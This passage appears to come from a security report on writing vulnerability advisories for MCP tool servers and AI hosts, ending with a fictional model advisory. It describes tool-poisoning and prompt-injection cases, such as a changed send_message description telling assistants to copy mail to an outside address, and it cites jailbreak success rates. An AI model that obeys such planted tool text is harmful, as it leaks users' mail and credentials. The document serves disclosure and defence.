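Coordinated disclosure works best when there is a faulty version and a maintainer who wants to replace it. Suppose the operator of a remote mail server adds a hostile instruction to the text of the `send_message` tool, then removes it a week later. The finder has no version number to cite, and the operator, who would normally confirm the report, is the suspect. Even an honest operator can repair a server after a break-in without telling anyone.

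The first difficulty is proving that a server changed its tool list. Padilla's scanner compares two copies of the list fetched 30 seconds apart, or before and after a single call, so it catches only servers that change during the test. To prove a change that lasted a week, someone must have saved the earlier text with its date. Hosts are well placed to do this because they already receive every tool list, and a saved copy would also show which users were connected while the hostile text was live.

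The second difficulty is reaching the users. A hosting company can take a server down, but it does not know who connected to it. A registry could do more:

- It could store each server's tool definitions with dates, which the official registry does not do.
- It could require a security contact from the verified account or domain behind each name.
- It could attach a warning to an entry and pass it to clients that look the entry up.
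- It could show whether a server requires a login, as Padilla recommends.

A registry's copy would not be conclusive, because an operator can send the registry clean text and its customers something else. Reports from several hosts would be better evidence. A registry's warnings would also miss users who typed in the server's address themselves. One project can have many entries, and a single repository appeared 35 times in the catalogue that Ananto and colleagues used.

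Someone at the registry would also have to decide which changes deserve a warning. Most rewritten descriptions are harmless, and a false accusation could ruin a small developer, so each report needs the careful checking that CNAs already struggle to provide. Registries could start with the most dangerous live servers, which seem to stay online longer. Of the 41 servers that Padilla rated critical on 21 July, nine (22%) were gone three days later, compared with 41.6% of all the servers he had confirmed that day.

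## Naming what is affected

An advisory must let readers work out whether they are affected. A package name and a range of versions are enough for the mail server that saves attachments without checking their file names. When the operator of a remote mail server has added a hostile instruction to `send_message` for a week, readers need to know the server's address, the dates, and the text of the instruction. The common advisory formats handle names and versions well, but they have few fields other than free text for these other details.

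### Package names and version ranges

The path flaw in Anthropic's Git server, CVE-2025-68145, appears in several formats. In the CVE record that GCVE (2025) reproduces, GitHub, the CNA that assigned the identifier, gave the vendor as `modelcontextprotocol`, the product as `servers` and the affected versions as everything below 2025.12.17. Each CNA types in the vendor and product names itself, so another CNA might spell them differently.

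NVD uses names from the Common Platform Enumeration (CPE), which gives each product a structured identifier. NVD's entry for the same flaw lists the vendor as `lfprojects` and the product as `model_context_protocol_servers`. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025) gives both names and a third, `mcp-server-git` on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. Users install the server under the third name, so it is the one they will find in their own files.

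GitHub's advisory database also uses the PyPI name. It publishes its records in the OSV (Open Source Vulnerability) format, which was designed around open-source packages. CIRCL's copy of one record, *GHSA-j22h-9j4x-23w5* (2025), gives the registry, the package name and a version range, with the flaw introduced at "0", meaning the earliest version, and fixed in 2025.12.18.

A package URL combines a package's registry and name in one string. OSV's entry for the server's `git_init` flaw, *GHSA-5cgr-j3jf-jw3v* (2025), contains `pkg:pypi/mcp-server-git`, and adding `@2025.7.1` would identify a single release. An advisory, a company's software inventory and a scanner can all use the same string. Version 5.2 of the CVE record format has a field for package URLs, but GitHub's CVE record for the path flaw, which uses that version, omits the field.

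The Common Security Advisory Framework (CSAF) suits companies that ship many products containing other people's code. A CSAF document lists the publisher's products and gives each one a status for each vulnerability, such as "known affected", "fixed", "under investigation" or "known not affected". "Known not affected" is useful because a product's absence from an advisory may only mean that nobody has checked it. The publisher has to give a reason for this status, for example that the product lacks the vulnerable code or never runs it. Documents that give these statuses are known as VEX, for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange. Red Hat's VEX document for the Git server's path flaw, which GCVE summarises, lists one product as known not affected.

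### What a scanner does with them

Suppose a developer's laptop has `mcp-server-git` version 2025.7.1. A scanner checks it in four steps:

1. It reads the list of installed Python packages and finds the name and version.
2. It builds the package URL and looks for advisories that contain it.
3. For each advisory, it checks whether 2025.7.1 lies between the version that introduced the flaw and the one that fixed it.
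4. It reports the identifier, the severity score and the first fixed version.

Comparing versions as plain text in the third step would give the wrong order, placing 2025.9.25 after 2025.12.18 because 9 is greater than 1. The range in the OSV record therefore has the type "ECOSYSTEM", which means the scanner should use the registry's rules for ordering versions. The record for `git_init` also lists the eleven affected releases one by one, so a scanner can look up an exact match instead.

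Bad identifiers can break the second step. The OSV database also converts CVE records automatically. In OSV's *CVE-2025-68145* (2025), the conversion could not resolve the affected range from the CVE record, so it took a fixed version from NVD's data. It then attached the flaw to the whole `modelcontextprotocol/servers` repository, which holds several servers. OSV's list of affected versions ends with the 0.6 releases and includes none from 2025. A scanner that used only this list would miss the vulnerable version 2025.7.1, and one that matched on the repository might flag the filesystem server, which is not vulnerable. GitHub's record for the PyPI package has neither problem.

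At the CVE Program's July forum, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat said that inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers also make it hard for vendors to connect a flaw in upstream code to the products that contain it, and that customers get false alarms. Olandt recommended recording the package URLs of upstream sources in software inventories. For tool servers, this would also remove the need to search for "MCP", which returned mostly unrelated products when He and colleagues tried it.

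### Two fix versions for the Git server

Published accounts disagree about which release fixed the Git server's path flaw. The CVE record gives 2025.12.17 and advises users to upgrade to it "upon release". INCIBE gives the same version for the flaw in `git_diff` and `git_checkout`, also noting that it had not yet been released, and He and colleagues repeat it for both flaws. GitLab, however, lists all versions before 2025.12.18 as affected by the `git_diff` flaw.

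The maintainers' advisory confirms that 2025.12.18 is the fixed version. GitHub published the CVE record on the evening of 17 December 2025, before the fixed release existed, so it could only name the version it expected. Its database entry for the advisory, last modified on 20 December, lists 2025.12.18 as the version to upgrade to. GitHub never corrected the CVE record, and in September 2026 NVD's page still had 2025.12.17 in the description and 2025.12.18 at the end of the CPE range.

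The error makes little difference to a scanner, because the two ranges differ only on whether version 2025.12.17 is affected. It matters more to an administrator who follows the text by hand. According to the maintainers, a release with that number would still be vulnerable, and if none exists, the instruction cannot be followed.

The maintainers fixed the third flaw, CVE-2025-68143, in yet another version, 2025.9.25, by removing `git_init`. Users of that release were safe from this flaw but not from the other two. PT Security's *Unknown · Git-Mcp-Server · CVE-2025-68143* lists both "prior to 2025.9.25" and "prior to 2025.12.18" for the flaw, so readers cannot tell which applies. An advisory that covers several flaws should give the affected versions for each one.

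### The Python kit's credential flaw

In September 2026, the maintainers of the official MCP Python SDK described much more exactly what a flaw affects, in advisory GHSA-qx49-fqc8-xw99. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) quotes and summarises the advisory.

The flaw is in how a client logs in. When a tool server requires a login, the client asks it where its login service is. Affected versions of the kit did not always check the answer, so a malicious server could name a login service that the attacker ran. It could also name the user's real service but tell the client to send credentials to the attacker's address. The client then sent the attacker its long-lived secret, the one-time authorization code and the proof key that is supposed to make a stolen code useless. With these, the attacker could get a valid token from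 the real service. The security company Cycode, which reported the flaw, demonstrated the whole exchange. No model takes part in the login, so the flaw is model-independent.

| Part of the statement | What the advisory says |
|---|---|
| Versions, 1.x branch | 1.9.1 to 1.29.1, fixed in 1.30.0 |
| Versions, 2.x branch | 2.0.0 to 2.1.1, fixed in 2.2.0 |
| Role and transport | Applications that use the kit as a client over HTTP |
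| Named handlers | `OAuthClientProvider`, `ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider`, `PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider` and the deprecated `RFC7523OAuthClientProvider` |
| Circumstances | The client can connect to a server it does not fully control while it holds credentials for a real login service |
| Not affected | Servers built with the kit, local (stdio) clients, and clients that attach their own tokens |
| Severity | 7.5 for two handlers that work without a person, 6.5 for the interactive one |

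The maintainers needed two ranges because they support two branches. A single range covering everything before 2.2.0 would wrongly include 1.30.0, which has the fix. The OSV format can express the two ranges as two pairs of events, so a scanner can identify the affected versions automatically.

Developers benefit most from the handler names. A handler is a class that manages one way of logging in. Model Context Protocol's *client_credentials*, the kit's documentation, explains that `ClientCredentialsOAuthProvider` logs in with a client ID and a secret, and `PrivateKeyJWTOAuthProvider` with a signed token. A developer can search a project for these names in seconds. The search should include the project's dependencies, because a framework may create the handler in its own code.

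The exclusions matter because the same package serves people who build clients and people who build servers. Someone who installed it to write a calendar server has the vulnerable code on disk but never runs it. A scanner checks only the package and its version, so it gives this developer the same alert as the maker of a host that logs in to dozens of services. A vendor whose product contains the package could publish a VEX statement to tell its customers whether the product is affected, but the package's maintainers cannot list every application that uses it.

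The two scores differ because someone has to start the sign-in when the client uses the interactive handler. Under CVSS 3.1, that requirement lowers the score of this flaw, which only exposes data, from 7.5 to 6.5. The flaw's rating drops from high to medium, so an administrator who updates only for high scores would leave interactive applications unpatched. That would be a mistake for most of them. According to Cycode, the person approves the genuine login page, so the extra step gives them no chance to notice anything wrong.

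The maintainers' statement also includes a condition that a version range can't express. For the two machine-to-machine handlers, "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=", a setting that names the login service the credentials belong to. An application on 1.30.0 without that setting remains vulnerable, but a scanner will report it as fixed. The TypeScript kit has the same problem on a larger scale. KIberblick's *MCP-SDK* (2026) covers five advisories from 20 October, three of which require developers to change their own code or settings in addition to updating. One of the three concerns a kit that accepted tokens issued for other services, and the new check for this is off by default.

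The Python flaw had no CVE identifier as of 29 September, three weeks after the fixed versions came out. During that time, scanners that read GitHub's advisories could find it, but scanners that relied only on CVE records could not.

### Which details have a field

The conditions in the Python advisory all apply to ordinary software. A tool server adds several more, and the table compares each with the closest field in the current formats.

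| What the reader needs to know | Closest existing field | Field or free text |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | The CVE record's list of affected routines | A field, though one meant for functions in code |
| The parameter | None | Free text |
| Hash of the tool description | CSAF's hashes for identifying files | Free text, since a description is not a file |
| Endpoint of a hosted server | The CVE tag for hosted services | The tag has no address, which goes in free text |
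| Dates of a bad version | The CVE record's timeline | Dated entries, but with the meaning in prose |
| Transport | The CVE record's section on configurations | Free text |
| Protocol revision | The same section | Free text |
| Approval mode | The same section | Free text |
| Client | NVD's combinations of products | A field, if the client has a CPE name |
| Model | The same combinations | Usually free text, because few models have such names |
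| Other servers that must be present | NVD's combinations, or CSAF's "installed with" relation | A field |

The OSV format also lets each database define extra data. The Go programming language's vulnerability database uses this to list the affected functions, and Go's scanner warns developers only when their code can reach one of those functions. This is the best evidence that a narrower field can cut false alarms. It works because the database and the scanner come from the same project and use the same definitions for the data.

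**Tools and parameters.** OSV's record for `git_init` names the tool only in its summary and description. Many hosts let users turn off individual tools, and if the record named the tool in a separate field, a host could check whether the user had it turned on. Naming the parameter helps anyone writing a temporary rule. For the `git_diff` flaw, for example, an administrator who knows which argument is dangerous can block values that begin with a hyphen.

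**Transport.** OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1617* (2026) covers the Python kit's DNS rebinding flaw, which it scores at 7.6. It lists the affected versions in machine-readable form but describes the conditions in prose. The flaw affects servers that run over HTTP on the user's own machine without a login and without certain security settings. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* covers a flaw that lets one logged-in client use another's session if it knows the session's ID. It applies to two HTTP transports, and only with the kit's built-in token check. Sonatype, which tracks flaws in software components, lists another for a deprecated WebSocket transport that many users of the package have probably never turned on. KIberblick notes that the October flaws in the TypeScript kit do not affect stdio servers, the type most people connect to Claude Code or Cursor on their own machines. Most alarms about these flaws on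 laptops would therefore be false.

A package's version does not determine which protocol revision a connection uses. According to Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 2.0.0* (2026), part of a compatibility guide, the SDK's client first looks for the July 2026 revision and falls back to the older handshake if the server does not support it. Frameworks that use a lower-level part of the SDK never reach the new revision. One installed copy can therefore use sessions with one server and not with another, so an advisory for a session flaw should name the protocol revision in use as well as the package.

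A newer revision is also weak evidence of safety. According to Zuplo's guide, version 2.0.0 checks the identity of the login service, a check that Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0* (2026) does not find in the older branch. The maintainers still list 2.0.0 as affected by the credential flaw. The check covers a value that the login service returns after sign-in, but the flaw seems to arise earlier, when the client accepts the tool server's information about where to log in.

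**Approval mode and model.** An attack that uses a poisoned tool description may work only when the host sends mail without asking for approval, and only with some models. An advisory should include these facts, but a formal list of affected models would mislead, because readers would assume that unlisted models are safe when the finder may not have tested them. The advisory can instead state which models the finder tested and how often the attack worked on each.

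**Other servers.** NVD can record that a flaw needs two products together, and can mark one of them as required but not itself vulnerable. The Git server's entry should not list the filesystem server this way, because the Git server could destroy files on its own, and a code editor's built-in file functions could take the filesystem server's place. A scanner that applied the condition strictly would miss users who are at risk. PT Security mentions the filesystem server only in a sentence of its description. The combination field also does not help with the file reader and page fetcher, because neither is vulnerable.

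An advisory should not narrow its list of affected software based on conditions that the attacker controls. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* includes a flaw in which the Python kit's client fetched web addresses that a server put in a tool's output schema. The client is at risk only if a connected server declares such a schema, but a hostile server can always do that.

### Hashes, endpoints and dates for hosted tools

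*MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes a breach at Mittwald, a German web host whose customers could connect their AI assistants to its tool server to manage their hosting. An attacker used a flaw in the server to obtain session tokens, which keep users logged in, and broke into 56 customer projects. To find out whether they were exposed, customers need to know whether their assistant connected to the server while the attacker could read the tokens. Only Mittwald knows which version of the server it was running, and knowing it would not help customers tell whether they were exposed.

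The endpoint is the server's full web address. An advisory should also give the server's name in any registry that lists it, because the same service may have moved between addresses. If an operator runs separate copies for different regions or customers, the advisory should state which copies had the flaw.

Dates are less simple than a start and an end, because nobody may have seen the change happen. Suppose hosts saved these copies of the mail server's tool list:

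| Time (UTC) | Text of `send_message` |
|---|---|
| 2 March, 09:00 | Clean |
| 3 March, 14:00 | Hostile |
| 9 March, 08:00 | Hostile |
| 9 March, 20:00 | Clean |

The saved copies prove that the server sent the hostile text on 3 and 9 March. The change could have come at any time after 09:00 on 2 March, and the repair at any time before 20:00 on 9 March. For checking mail logs, the advisory should give the longer period and state which moments are confirmed. It should also extend the end of that period, because clients may have used a stored copy of the tool list for a while after the repair.

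A hash has a narrower use, which is to check whether a particular host received this exact text. The advisory has to state how to calculate it, because the same tool entry can arrive with its fields in a different order or with different spacing, and each variation produces a different hash. The advisory should specify the fields that the hash covers, such as the name, description and parameter schema, a fixed way of writing them out, and the hashing method. A host that adds a server's identifier to each tool name should hash the name as the server sent it.

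A hash also lets an advisory identify a hostile description without printing it, so the advisory can warn users without showing attackers the wording that worked. Users whose hosts kept old tool lists can search them for a match.

A published hash of the hostile description will miss variants, because an attacker can change one letter for each customer. If an honest operator was breached, the advisory can publish the hash of the genuine description, and users can treat any other description from that period as suspect. If the operator is the attacker, there is no trustworthy text to publish, and users can only compare against the copy they approved. If the description never changed, as with the secret copying in `postmark-mcp`, comparing hashes will not reveal the attack. An advisory can identify the bad releases of a local package by version number, but for a remote server it can give only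 the endpoint and dates.

### Bills of materials that describe tools

Users need a record to match all of these identifiers against. Dependency scanners already work from a software bill of materials (SBOM), an inventory of the packages in a product with their versions and often their package URLs. An SBOM for a mail assistant would list the tool server's package but none of its tools.

Hao and Tan (2026), in *MCP Pitfall Lab*, propose an extended inventory called the Semantic MCP-BOM. It records each tool's name, description and parameter schema, and marks the parameters that can do the most damage, such as recipients and web addresses. It also records whether the tool is a source of sensitive data, a "sink" that can send or change things, or both. The inventory also covers the checks the server performs before acting, whether the server logs the arguments of risky calls, and, optionally,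 traces from test runs.

For `send_message`, the entry would contain the full description, label the tool as a sink, and mark the recipient as a high-risk parameter. If an advisory later published the hash of a malicious description, a company could compare it with the hashes of its stored descriptions and find the affected assistants without contacting any server. An administrator could also use the source and sink labels to find assistants that have both a tool that reads contracts and one that can send data out.

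Hao and Tan tested whether the inventory reveals common mistakes in tool servers. They defined six:

- descriptions that contain policy, such as "always send to" a certain address
- parameters that accept any recipient or address
- forwarding data from one tool to another without limits
- images whose text steers a later tool call
- missing audit logs
- servers that do not check risky inputs themselves

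A checker that read only the static fields looked for four of the six. Its F1 score, which combines the share of mistakes it found with the share of its findings that were correct, was 0.727, where 1 is perfect. When the researchers hardened the servers in three workflows (email, documents and cryptocurrency), findings fell from 27 to 16. The researchers built or configured the servers for these tests, so the checker's accuracy on other people's servers is unknown.

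The static inventory could not detect the other two mistakes, text in images and forwarding between tools. Whether an agent passes a contract from one tool to another depends on what the model does, so Hao and Tan had to record actual runs to find out. The labels can therefore show that a leak is possible in a given installation, but not that it has happened.

An inventory also goes out of date when a server changes its tools. A company that made its inventory at installation could miss the week in March when the tools were hostile. To show what the tools were on a given date, the inventory would need a new entry each time the host received a changed tool list.

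### What extra fields cost

Every new field adds work for whoever fills it in, often a volunteer who already has too many reports to check. Even familiar fields can stay wrong for months, as the fix version in the Git server's CVE record did.

A record that wrongly excludes a transport does more harm than one that doesn't mention the transport. If the transport is missing, users of stdio servers spend a few minutes ruling out a false alarm, but a wrong exclusion makes a scanner hide a real flaw from the people who have it. A correct result of "not affected" can also become wrong if an administrator switches a server from stdio to HTTP, even if nothing new is installed. Scanners should therefore use conditions such as transport to decide which alarms to show first, and keep the others visible.

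A field is worth adding to an advisory when a program on the user's side has data to compare with it. The host has data on which tools are on, which transport and address each connection uses, and whether it asks the user before calling a tool. Ordinary dependency scanners lack this data because they read lists of packages, so the new fields would be useful only if hosts read them.

The tool's name and the transport are the best candidates for dedicated fields. Maintainers already give both in prose, as the advisories for the Git server and the two kits show, so the added work is small. The endpoint and dates are worth adding for any hosted service, because a version range doesn't identify what was affected. Hashes are needed only when the text itself was hostile. The model and the approval mode can stay in prose for now, because a short field would leave out the success rates and test conditions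 needed to interpret them.

Databases could start by using the OSV format's space for extra data, without waiting for a new standard. They would first have to agree on names. The records for one flaw in the Git server already list the server under three product names, and a scanner could do little with a transport field that one database filled with "stdio" and another with "local".

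## Describing fixes and mitigations, with a complete example

Once readers know that a flaw affects them, they need to know what to do and how much it will protect them. A fix removes the flaw, while a mitigation leaves it in place but makes an attack less likely or less harmful. A workaround is a mitigation that people can apply without a new version, often by giving up a feature.

The fix for the mail server that saves attachments without checking their file names is to add that check. Running the server in a container that can reach only the attachments folder is a mitigation, and turning off the attachment tool is a workaround.

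A workaround can protect better than a vendor's patch. In Flowise, a program for building AI applications, one tool starts a local tool server by running a command that the user supplies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Flowise Flaw Gives Attackers Full Server Control* describes how importing a stranger's workflow was enough to run a hostile command. The developers added a list of permitted commands and a filter on arguments, but the security company Obsidian found a way around them. The workaround, switching the tool to an HTTP connection, removes this route completely.

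Fixing the cause can also preserve a feature that a cruder patch would break. In March 2026, attackers exploited a flaw in Langflow, a similar program, through an endpoint that let people run shared workflows without logging in. Aviral Srivastava, who found the flaw, explained in The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026) that requiring a login would have broken that feature. He instead recommended removing the parameter that let visitors supply their own code.

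### Why an upgrade is often not enough

An upgrade replaces code, but much of the harm from a tool-server flaw lies outside the code.

Suppose a new version of a host compares each tool description with the approved one. If a hostile description is already in place when the user updates, the host may record it as the approved version and then protect it from change. The update therefore has to discard old approvals or compare them with a known clean copy.

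Langflow had a similar problem with stored accounts. By default it logged visitors in automatically as a superuser, an account with full control. According to *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability*, versions up to 1.10.1 also created a superuser with a standard name and password. Langflow was supposed to delete this account when an operator turned automatic login off, but kept it if anyone had used it, so the server could still accept the standard password.

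Stolen credentials also keep working after an upgrade until someone replaces them. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) reports that an attacker ran other users' workflows with a prompt to "leak api keys". Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* passes on advice to replace keys after suspicious activity. Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*, advises treating every key on a server that was open to the internet as compromised. Cornelißen's advice is safer because theft through ordinary tool calls may never look suspicious.

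A hosted tool gives its users nothing to install, but they may still have to search their mail and revoke access.

Changing the model is only a mitigation, because even the most resistant model in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests followed 0.4% of the attacks. At that rate, an attacker who sent a thousand similar emails would succeed about four times.

### Who can take each action

Advice is useful only to someone who controls the component that has to change. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts 49 attacks by where a defence can be applied, using six layers: the model provider, the host, the client, the server, the network connection, and the registry with the rest of the supply chain.

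Each attack has a primary layer, the earliest point with enough authority and information to prevent it, and a secondary layer, which limits the damage if prevention fails. In the example of a rug pull, the primary layer is the review before a tool is trusted. The review can examine only the tool's text and declared behaviour, so a tool that turns hostile later will pass, and the host has to catch it at run time.

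The table below uses the layers to list actions for a hosted mail server whose description changed. The taxonomy has no layer for administrators or users, so the last two rows extend it.

| Who | What they can do | What they cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to resist hostile descriptions | Guarantee that it always will |
| Server author or operator | Restore the text, close the way in, publish the dates and the genuine description's hash | Clear approvals stored in users' hosts |
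| Client maker | Ask again when a definition changes, and show every recipient | See code on the server that secretly copies mail |
| Registry | Attach a warning to the entry | Warn people who typed in the address themselves |
| Administrator | Block the server, require approval for sending, search the mail logs | Repair the server |
| User | Disconnect the server and withdraw the approval | Find out alone when the text changed |

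Rostamzadeh and colleagues put the primary defence against tool poisoning in the registry layer. That works for a company that permits only servers from a vetted registry, but many users connect to servers without consulting one, so an advisory should always include a step the host or its user can take.

The researchers also estimated how fully 13 existing products cover each layer. They found the network and host layers poorly protected, with no product covering more than 38% of the host attacks. They judged the products by their design, without testing them. Their figures also conflict, as one table gives ToolHive full coverage of the registry layer, while another marks it as not covering tool poisoning, which belongs to that layer.

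### How developers repaired 53 vulnerabilities

Shi and colleagues examined what happened after people reported vulnerabilities in tool servers. They collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers, 35 from the National Vulnerability Database and 18 from GitHub issues. In 43 of the vulnerabilities, outside input reached a sensitive operation such as a system command or a file path.

| Outcome | Vulnerabilities |
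|---|---|
| Developers repaired it as a priority | 33 |
| Developers repaired it as a low priority | 8 |
| Developers replied but did not repair it | 9 |
| No response | 3 |

Among the 41 repairs, developers rewrote the risky operation more safely in 19, cleaned the input in 17, removed the feature in three and isolated the server in two. The average repair changed about 204 lines in 3.3 files and came 37 days after disclosure. The line and file averages may exaggerate the work, because one large change can raise them and developers often include unrelated edits. The unrepaired flaws had been public for an average of 92 days when the study ended.

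Shi and colleagues call the repairs mitigations because four of the 41 repaired flaws remained exploitable. The developer of Markdownify, the server that converts web pages to text, added a check that rejected private network addresses, but a user pointed out that the check came from another project and had the same gaps. An advisory for such a repair should state which inputs the new check rejects, so that others can test whether it is complete.

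### Security guidance in tool descriptions

A server author can also use tool descriptions to warn the model, since the model reads them. Shi and colleagues collected 1,856 tools and found security guidance in only 7% of the descriptions. Their program, SpellSmith, adds four things to a risky tool's description: the sensitive operation it performs, the parameters that may carry hostile input, the likely types of weakness, and the calls the model should refuse. In a separate reflection step, the model checks each planned call against the user's request before making it.

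The test used GPT-4o and 792 malicious prompts based on the real vulnerabilities. The prompts covered 130 tools and used ten known jailbreak techniques. The table counts a prompt if at least one attempt with it succeeded.

| Guidance in the description | Successful prompts without reflection | With reflection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 506 (63.9%) | 25 (3.2%) |
| A general warning about hostile input | 225 (28.4%) | 12 (1.5%) |
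| A specific warning about the wrong weakness | 101 (12.8%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| SpellSmith's specific warning | 72 (9.1%) | 1 (0.1%) |

The warning that named the wrong flaw worked much better than the general one, so the benefit may come mostly from a detailed warning making the model cautious, and less from naming the right flaw.

The 0.1% result also requires both the server author, who can rewrite the description, and the host, which has to run the reflection step. An author who publishes only the new description should expect a result closer to 9%, and reflection alone did better than that.

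SpellSmith assumes an honest server, so it does not protect against tool poisoning. It also leaves the faulty code in place, so anyone who can call the server directly can still exploit it. All the attacks tested were prompts, so the results may not carry over to hostile text in an email or a web page. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the warnings made the model refuse legitimate requests. They also claim that SpellSmith matches code repairs at lower cost, but report no experiment that compares the two.

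Such guidance is a reasonable mitigation while the developer repairs the code, but an advisory should not list it as the fix. The advisory should also mention that the new text changes the description's hash, which will trigger an alert in hosts that pin the hash.

### Langflow's incomplete fix

Langflow can offer its workflows as tools over MCP, so a flaw in its login can expose a whole set of tools. IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, announced three login flaws in four months, all of which an attacker can exploit without involving a model.

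| Date in 2026 | Flaw | Version with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | CVE-2026-9103: the automatic login gave anyone who asked a superuser token valid for 365 days | 1.10.1 |
| 21 August | An MCP login check treated some callers without credentials as the superuser | 1.11.2 |
| 28 October | CVE-2026-93680: improper authentication let an attacker without an account bypass security restrictions | 1.13.0 |

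IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026) covers the July flaw, and its *Langflow is affected by multiple authentication bypass, path traversal* covers the August one. IBM described the August flaw as an incomplete fix of an earlier flaw, which it did not name.

The same thing happened in October. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) quotes IBM's description of one flaw as "an incomplete remediation of an auto-login security control", but does not match it to an identifier. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, identifies it as CVE-2026-93680. He says earlier fixes shortened the token's lifetime but still let anyone obtain a token. The earlier flaw was therefore probably CVE-2026-9103.

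If so, administrators who moved to 1.10.1 in July remained exposed for almost four months while believing they were safe. A scanner using the July range would not have flagged 1.10.1, because that range ends at 1.10.0. IBM's October range, 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, corrects this. Advice to install the newest release of one's own branch would also have failed, because 1.12.8, released the same day as 1.13.0, still had the flaw.

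An advisory for an incomplete fix should name the earlier identifier and version, explain what the earlier fix left open, and tell people who installed it that they need to update again. If Trent is right, two sentences would have been enough: "If you installed 1.10.1 because of CVE-2026-9103, you still need 1.13.0. The earlier fix shortened the token's lifetime but did not require a password to get one." The publisher should also link to the new advisory from the old one, where some administrators will look first. The change history of IBM's July bulletin lists only its initial publication.

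Administrators should be careful with version ranges from other sources. A public module for the testing program Metasploit uses CVE-2026-93680 to list a server's tools without credentials. According to The Hacker News, the module's author lists only versions 1.5.0 to 1.11.4 as affected. That may be the range in which the module works, so administrators should follow IBM's wider range.

The fix also changes how people log in. Langflow's *release notes* list required authentication as a breaking change in 1.13. Administrators should back up the database, the secret key and uploaded files, then prepare the existing account for a password. Anyone who skips these steps may be locked out, and deleting and reinstalling Langflow to get back in can permanently destroy workflows. An advisory that omits such steps gives people a reason to return to the vulnerable version.

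### Stating a mitigation

IBM lists no workaround for CVE-2026-93680 and does not say in its bulletin whether servers with automatic login turned off are vulnerable. Administrators who cannot upgrade yet most need that answer. A useful mitigation entry has five parts, shown here for the automatic login setting.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Action | Require a password on the Langflow server |
| Exact setting | `LANGFLOW_AUTO_LOGIN=False`, with your own values for `LANGFLOW_SUPERUSER` and `LANGFLOW_SUPERUSER_PASSWORD` |
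| What it prevents | Visitors opening the editor without signing in |
| What risk remains | It may not stop CVE-2026-93680, versions up to 1.10.1 may still accept the standard account, and stolen keys still work |
| How to check | From another machine, open the editor without signing in and call the API without a key. Then try the standard name and password. All three attempts should fail |

The setting comes from Langflow's *api keys and authentication*, which recommends replacing the default account details for the same reason. The check matters because the setting alone did not remove the old account.

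When a mitigation concerns a model's behaviour, the check should test the host where possible. For example, an administrator can connect a harmless test server and edit one word of a tool's description to see whether the host prompts the user again. One trial is usually enough, because the host either prompts the user or doesn't.

### A model advisory

The following example advisory is fictional, including its companies, products, dates, measurements and test results. Example Mail runs a hosted mail server, and Example Desk is a host made by another company, Example Software. An attacker used a stolen staff password to change the mail server's description of `send_message`.

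> **Title:** Example Desk kept using Example Mail's `send_message` tool after its description changed, exposing mail sent from 2 to 10 March 2026
>
> **Identifier:** CVE-2026-XXXXX (placeholder)
>
> **Summary:** An attacker changed the description of a tool that AI assistants use to send mail, instructing them to add an outside address to each message. Example Desk did not ask users to approve the change, so a stranger may have received their mail. Updating does not undo this, so follow the steps below even if you have already updated.
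>
> **Affected items**
>
> - Example Desk 4.0.0 to 4.6.2. Version 4.7.0 has the fix.
> - Example Mail's hosted server at `https://eu.mail.example/mcp`, tool `send_message`. The hostile text was live from at least 3 March, 14:00, to 9 March, 08:00 UTC, and possibly from 2 March, 09:00, to 9 March, 20:00 UTC. Example Desk can reuse a tool list for a day, so check mail sent up to 10 March, 20:00 UTC.
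> - Not affected: Example Mail's US server, and mail sent without an assistant.
>
> **Conditions:** The assistant sent mail during this period, and the user had allowed `send_message` to run without asking. On 12 March, testers gave two models the changed text and 100 ordinary requests each. Model A added the outside address to 62 messages and Model B to 3. Nobody has tested other models, so treat them as affected.
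>
> **Weakness type:** CWE-367, time of check to time of use, in Example Desk. Attack technique: MITRE ATLAS AML.T0110.000, July 2026 release.
>
> **Severity:** Medium. Both scores assume that a mailbox is connected and `send_message` runs without approval.
>
> - CVSS 4.0: 6.0, from `AV:N/AC:L/AT:P/PR:N/UI:P`, then `VC:H` and N for every other harm metric
> - CVSS 3.1: 5.3, from `AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:R/S:U`, then `C:H` and N for every other harm metric
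>
> If your assistant sent confidential mail in this period, check the log today.
>
> **Detection**
>
> 1. Search your sent-mail log for `archive@collector.example` between 2 March, 09:00, and 10 March, 20:00 UTC.
> 2. In Example Desk, open Settings, Tools, History and compare the saved SHA-256 hashes for `send_message` with the genuine one, `5b1e…09ac`. The hash covers the tool's name, description and parameter schema, written as JSON with sorted keys and no spaces. A different hash means that your assistant received changed text.
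>
> **Immediate steps for users**
>
> 1. Withdraw the approval for `send_message` and close conversations that began before 10 March, 20:00 UTC.
> 2. If the log contains the outside address, replace any passwords or keys in those messages and tell the people whose information they contained.
> 3. Reconnect your mailbox. Example Mail found no sign that the attacker had seen access tokens, but cancelled them all on 9 March as a precaution.
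>
> **Immediate step for administrators who cannot update yet**
>
> - Action: require approval for every message.
> - Setting: `tools.send_message.approval = "always"`
> - Prevents: mail leaving before someone has seen its recipients.
> - Remaining risk: people may approve without reading, and other tools keep their old approvals.
> - Check: ask the assistant to send a test message. A prompt with the full recipient list should appear first.
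>
> **Lasting fix:** Install Example Desk 4.7.0. It turns off any tool whose definition has changed until the user approves the new one. The update deletes all earlier approvals, so expect one new prompt per tool. Version 4.7.0 cannot detect a change in a server's code. To check the update, connect to `https://test.desk.example/mcp`, which changes a harmless description after the first call. Example Desk should turn that tool off. Example Mail now requires two employees to approve a change to a tool description, and its customers have nothing to install.
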